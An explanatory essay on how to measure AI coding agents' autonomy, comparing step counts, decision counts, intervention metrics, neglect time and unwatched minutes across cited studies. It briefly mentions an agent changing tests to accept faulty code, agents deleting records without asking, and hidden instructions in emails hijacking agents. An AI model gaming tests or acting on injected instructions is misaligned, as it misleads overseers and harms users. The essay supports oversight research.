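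Companies that build their own agents often keep the number of steps low on purpose. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot phase. They report that 68% of these systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Their interviews suggest that organisations accept less capable agents in exchange for more control over them. A need for fast responses probably doesn't explain the low number of steps, since 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

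The 68% is a share of systems, not of runs, so a pilot with a few dozen users counts as much as a product with a million. Respondents came largely from the researchers' networks, and Pan and colleagues caution against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey is also more than a year old. It is better evidence of why builders limit their agents than of how many steps agents take today.

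### Waiting adds steps, and scripts remove them

Step counts partly depend on elapsed time, because some agents check repeatedly on a slow command (polling). Calls to write_stdin, the tool Codex uses for polling, made up about 61,000 (24%) of the 253,000 Codex tool calls that Zhu and colleagues could time. The model typically writes only about 40 tokens for such a call.

Suppose the agent in the 60-step job checks on its two test runs every 19 seconds, roughly the average length of a write_stdin call:

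| Length of each test run | Steps if the agent waits silently | Steps if it polls |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 60 | about 136 |
| 2 minutes | 60 | about 72 |

With polling, a slow test suite nearly doubles the step count, although the agent makes the same edits.

Leaving out polling calls wouldn't make the two products comparable. In TraceLab, Codex averaged 183 tool calls per session and Claude Code averaged 53. Removing 24% of Codex's calls would leave 139, still 2.6 times Claude Code's average. Dropping every write_stdin call would also remove too much, because some of them send input to a program or interrupt it, which can involve a real choice.

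Scripts have the opposite effect, because they let an agent do the same job in far fewer steps. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking whether 20 employees have stayed within budget. Normally the model requests one lookup, reads the result and requests the next, which takes 20 calls to the model. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes one script that performs all 20 lookups and returns only the names of people who overspent.

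Scripting mostly removes steps in which the model had little to decide. It doesn't help when the model has to think about each result before making the next call. On a customer service benchmark where agents made one or two calls at a time, Anthropic found that scripting left scores unchanged and raised costs by about 8%. Scripting may therefore bring the step count closer to the number of decisions. But when a developer turns it on, steps per turn could drop without any change in how independently the agent works.

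### What a count of decisions would need

Even without polling and scripts, a step can be anything from fixing a typo to choosing a program's whole design. Counting decisions would require a rule for which steps had real alternatives, and a judge to apply it.

In the auth.ts job, running the tests and reading the files that failed were close to automatic. The edit required a decision, because the agent could have changed the code or changed the tests to accept the faulty code. By that reasoning, the job has four steps and one decision.

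One possible rule for identifying a decision is to replay the moment and see whether the agent would do something else. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that could help with this, although they were built to test models for bad behaviour. The researchers cut a recorded session just before an agent did something undesirable and had nine models write the next response. Judge models then grouped the responses that proposed equivalent actions and scored them.

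An analyst can replay a step ten times and calculate the effective number of alternatives as 1 / Σp², where p is each option's share of the replays. If the agent runs the tests every time, the result is 1, and the step had no real alternative. If it picks one database five times, another three times and a third twice, the result is about 2.6, and the step had real alternatives.

That rule would still miss some important decisions and include some trivial ones. It would count no decision if ten replays all deleted the same customer records, but would count one if they gave a variable ten different names. The rule would also have to account for what is at stake.

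Anthropic's June 2026 study of expertise in Claude Code uses a model to classify decisions instead of using replays. The model reads each session and lists all the "meaningful decisions". It sorts them into planning, such as what to do and what counts as done, and execution, such as which files to change and which commands to run, and attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

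Anthropic also counted actions, which makes it possible to check whether action counts say anything about who decides:

| Sessions | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | about 8 |
| Average | about 10 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | about 16 |

Action counts carry some information, since Claude takes twice as many actions when it controls the plan as when the user controls the details. But the counts also vary with the user's expertise, from about five actions per prompt for novices to 12 for experts. When Anthropic compared similar kinds of work and users, each step up its five-level expertise scale added only 9% to the count, or about 41% from bottom to top. Most of the gap between novices and experts must therefore come from other differences between their sessions.

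The decision shares depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. If a user specifies one detail of a login page and Claude chooses the other four, the user has made 20% of the execution decisions. If the classifier merges Claude's four choices into two, the user's share rises to 33%. It is also unclear who should get credit when Claude proposes three approaches and the user picks one.

Checking the classifier is difficult. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake about what counts as a decision. Anthropic also says that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to establish whether the classifiers are right. People can judge narrower questions more reliably. When pairs of annotators reviewed 100 TraceDance test cases, both confirmed the specific behaviour in 84% of them. "Did the agent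 delete anything without asking?" is probably a better question for a judge than "What did the agent decide?"

### Messages that no person wrote

The number of steps per turn also depends on where a turn begins, which is usually defined as when a person sends a message. But the software around an agent sends messages too, and these often appear in logs as user messages. They include reminders, instructions for particular skills and "heartbeats", which are scheduled messages that wake the agent to check whether anything needs doing.

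Min and colleagues separated the two kinds of message in 252,557 sessions with Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that people use for communication, scheduling and other everyday tasks. People wrote 74.8% of the input messages in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw. The last two rows below follow from their averages:

| Average per session | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Messages written by people | 5.8 | 3.3 |
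| Messages generated by software | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| Tool calls | 52.4 | 22.2 |
| Tool calls per message of either kind | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Tool calls per human message | 9.0 | 6.7 |

Claude Code does more than three times as much per turn as OpenClaw if every message starts a new turn, but about a third more if only human messages do. Most of these agents ran models from ByteDance's Doubao family, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

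The choice affects times even more. Suppose someone writes to an agent at 6 pm on Friday and next looks at it at 8 am on Monday. A heartbeat wakes the agent every half hour, and it spends 20 seconds checking an inbox. This can accurately be described as 124 turns of 20 seconds, 41 minutes of work, or 62 hours without human input. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of tool calls, and automated health checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0 out of 10, among the highest scores of any activity. Nobody was directing those agents, but a routine check may leave an agent very little to decide.

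Human messages can't always be told apart from automatic ones. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when Claude Code starts further sessions of itself, the messages it writes to them may look just like ones a person typed. A check of 100 supposedly human messages from the heaviest user of such methods found no obvious errors. Zero errors in 100 would normally put the error rate below about 3%, but a reviewer might not recognise a machine-written message that looks human.

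Models make similar mistakes. When Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each tool call, Claude sometimes wrongly concluded that one was, for example because the agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, as upper limits.

### Counting how often people step in

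Another approach is to count the human's actions instead of the agent's. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define two such measures. Let vᵢ be the number of times a person must intervene in task i, out of n tasks:

HITL load = Σ vᵢ, added up over completed tasks only

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with vᵢ ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with as much help as it needs. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, which is a TCR@0 of 35%.

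Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no interventions | 4 | 5 |
| Completed with one | 3 | 0 |
| Completed with three | 2 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 5 |
| HITL load | 9 | 0 |
| Interventions per completed task | 1 | 0 |
| TCR@0 | 40% | 50% |
| TCR@1 | 70% | 50% |
| TCR@3 | 90% | 50% |

Agent B has a perfect HITL load because it fails every task on which it would need help. Dividing by the number of completed tasks doesn't fix this. The TCR@k figures show that B is slightly better for someone who can't be reached, while A is much better for someone who can answer a question or two. Slow tests and polling don't improve either agent's scores.

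Kolluri and colleagues study security, in particular how hidden instructions in an email or web page can hijack an agent. Their software tracks which data come from untrusted sources and checks each tool call against a policy. No people took part in the experiments. Instead, every call that the policy can't clear counts as one intervention, on the assumption that a person would approve it. The measure therefore covers permissions, but not the corrections and missing context that people often supply when they interrupt Claude Code.

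The number of interventions also depends on what the agent asks for. In one of their examples, an email contains a to-do list with ten items. The agent can ask for approval of each item, or ask once whether the person trusts the email and then carry out all ten. The second method cuts the count by 90%, but the person approves ten actions without seeing any of them individually.

### Neglect time

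Robotics researchers faced this problem long before coding agents existed. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a robot's autonomy be measured by its *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. If a robot drives towards a target and hits a tree, its neglect time ends at the collision, even if its motor keeps running.

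For a coding agent, the clock would stop when the agent got stuck, so the three hours that the iPhone app agent spent frozen would not count. Stopping the clock requires knowing whether the agent is making progress, which can be hard to judge at the time. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its target quickly while driving into a dead end. A coding agent can likewise pass test after test while building the wrong thing.

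Neglect time has some of the same weaknesses as elapsed time. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A user who doesn't trust the robot also steps in sooner, which shortens the measured time even though the robot hasn't changed.

They therefore combine neglect time (NT) with interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time a person spends instructing the robot and working out what it needs:

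Attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

Fan-out = (IE + NT) / IE

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can manage at once. Suppose a developer spends two minutes writing a request and the agent then works usefully for 18. Attention demand is 10% (two of the 20 minutes) and fan-out is ten. If the developer instead spends 20 minutes on detailed instructions and the agent works for an hour, attention demand rises to 25% and fan-out falls to four. The second run is more than three times as long, but it uses more of the developer's time per hour of useful work.

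Measuring neglect time in advance was unreliable. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood placed simulated robots at random points and timed how long they could run alone, but these times were consistently longer than people actually left the robots alone. Users changed a robot's course early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it shorter goals because they didn't trust it with longer ones. A benchmark that times agents with no user present could likewise overestimate how long people will leave them alone.

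Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets a new command. This is close to the length of a turn, except that a turn also includes time when the agent is stuck. They stress that activity isn't the same as neglect, because a user may watch the robot the whole time.

### A score that adds steps and hours

Since steps and hours each have faults, it may seem sensible to combine them. Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, do this as part of a score for how deeply AI has become embedded in an organisation's work. For each interaction, they calculate

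u = a × (steps without user intervention) + b × (active hours)

where a and b are weights that the organisation chooses. Active hours exclude idle time. They then multiply each u by a novelty weight between 0 and 1, add up the results to get U, and calculate the autonomy factor

A = 1 + γ ln(1 + U)

where γ is another adjustable constant. The logarithm stops very long runs from dominating. If only hours count, and b and γ are both 1, a 20-hour run has a factor of 4.0 and a one-hour run has 1.7.

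Slow tests with polling inflate both the step count and the elapsed time, so adding the two measures doesn't cancel their errors. The logarithm reduces the combined error but doesn't remove it. With a weight of 0.1 per step, 1 per hour and γ = 1, the polling version of the 60-step job has a factor of about 3.7 with the slow tests and 3.1 with the fast ones.

The novelty weight is more useful because it is low for a request that closely resembles a recent one. The weekend's 124 heartbeats would count for little more than a single check. But it wouldn't help with polling inside one long turn, because it compares whole requests.

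The full quotient multiplies autonomy by several other factors, including the user's rank, so the same agent run counts seven times as much for a chief executive as for a junior employee. Rajah and colleagues illustrate the score only with made-up scenarios, so there is no evidence yet that it tracks how independently agents work.

### When minutes are the right unit

Minutes are a better measure than counts of steps or decisions when harm can grow until someone notices it. If an agent has published a password or left an expensive server running, what matters is how long nobody was watching, regardless of how many more steps the agent has taken.

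For this purpose, an analyst should keep much of the time that other methods remove. An agent that is sleeping or waiting for a build still has access to the developer's accounts and may act as soon as it wakes. Time after a turn can also count. In the auth.ts example, the agent finishes in 75 seconds and the developer goes to lunch for 40 minutes. If the fix is already live and has broken the login page, nobody will find out until the developer gets back. However, an hour-long turn contains no unwatched time if a developer watches all of it.

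Turn length is only a rough measure of how long an agent runs unsupervised, because logs record messages and interruptions but not whether anyone was watching the screen. Anthropic suggests that experienced users, who approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often, have switched to monitoring the agent as it works. It considers oversight effective when a person is in a position to intervene when it matters. If so, some long turns with no approvals may be well supervised, and approving every command without reading it provides little supervision.

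As agents get faster, they can also do more in an unwatched hour. In the TraceLab logs, the average step took 28 seconds, so an agent could take about 85 steps during a 40-minute lunch. An agent twice as fast could take 170. To limit what its agents could do unwatched, a company would have to keep shortening the time limit, or also limit the number of actions that are hard to undo.
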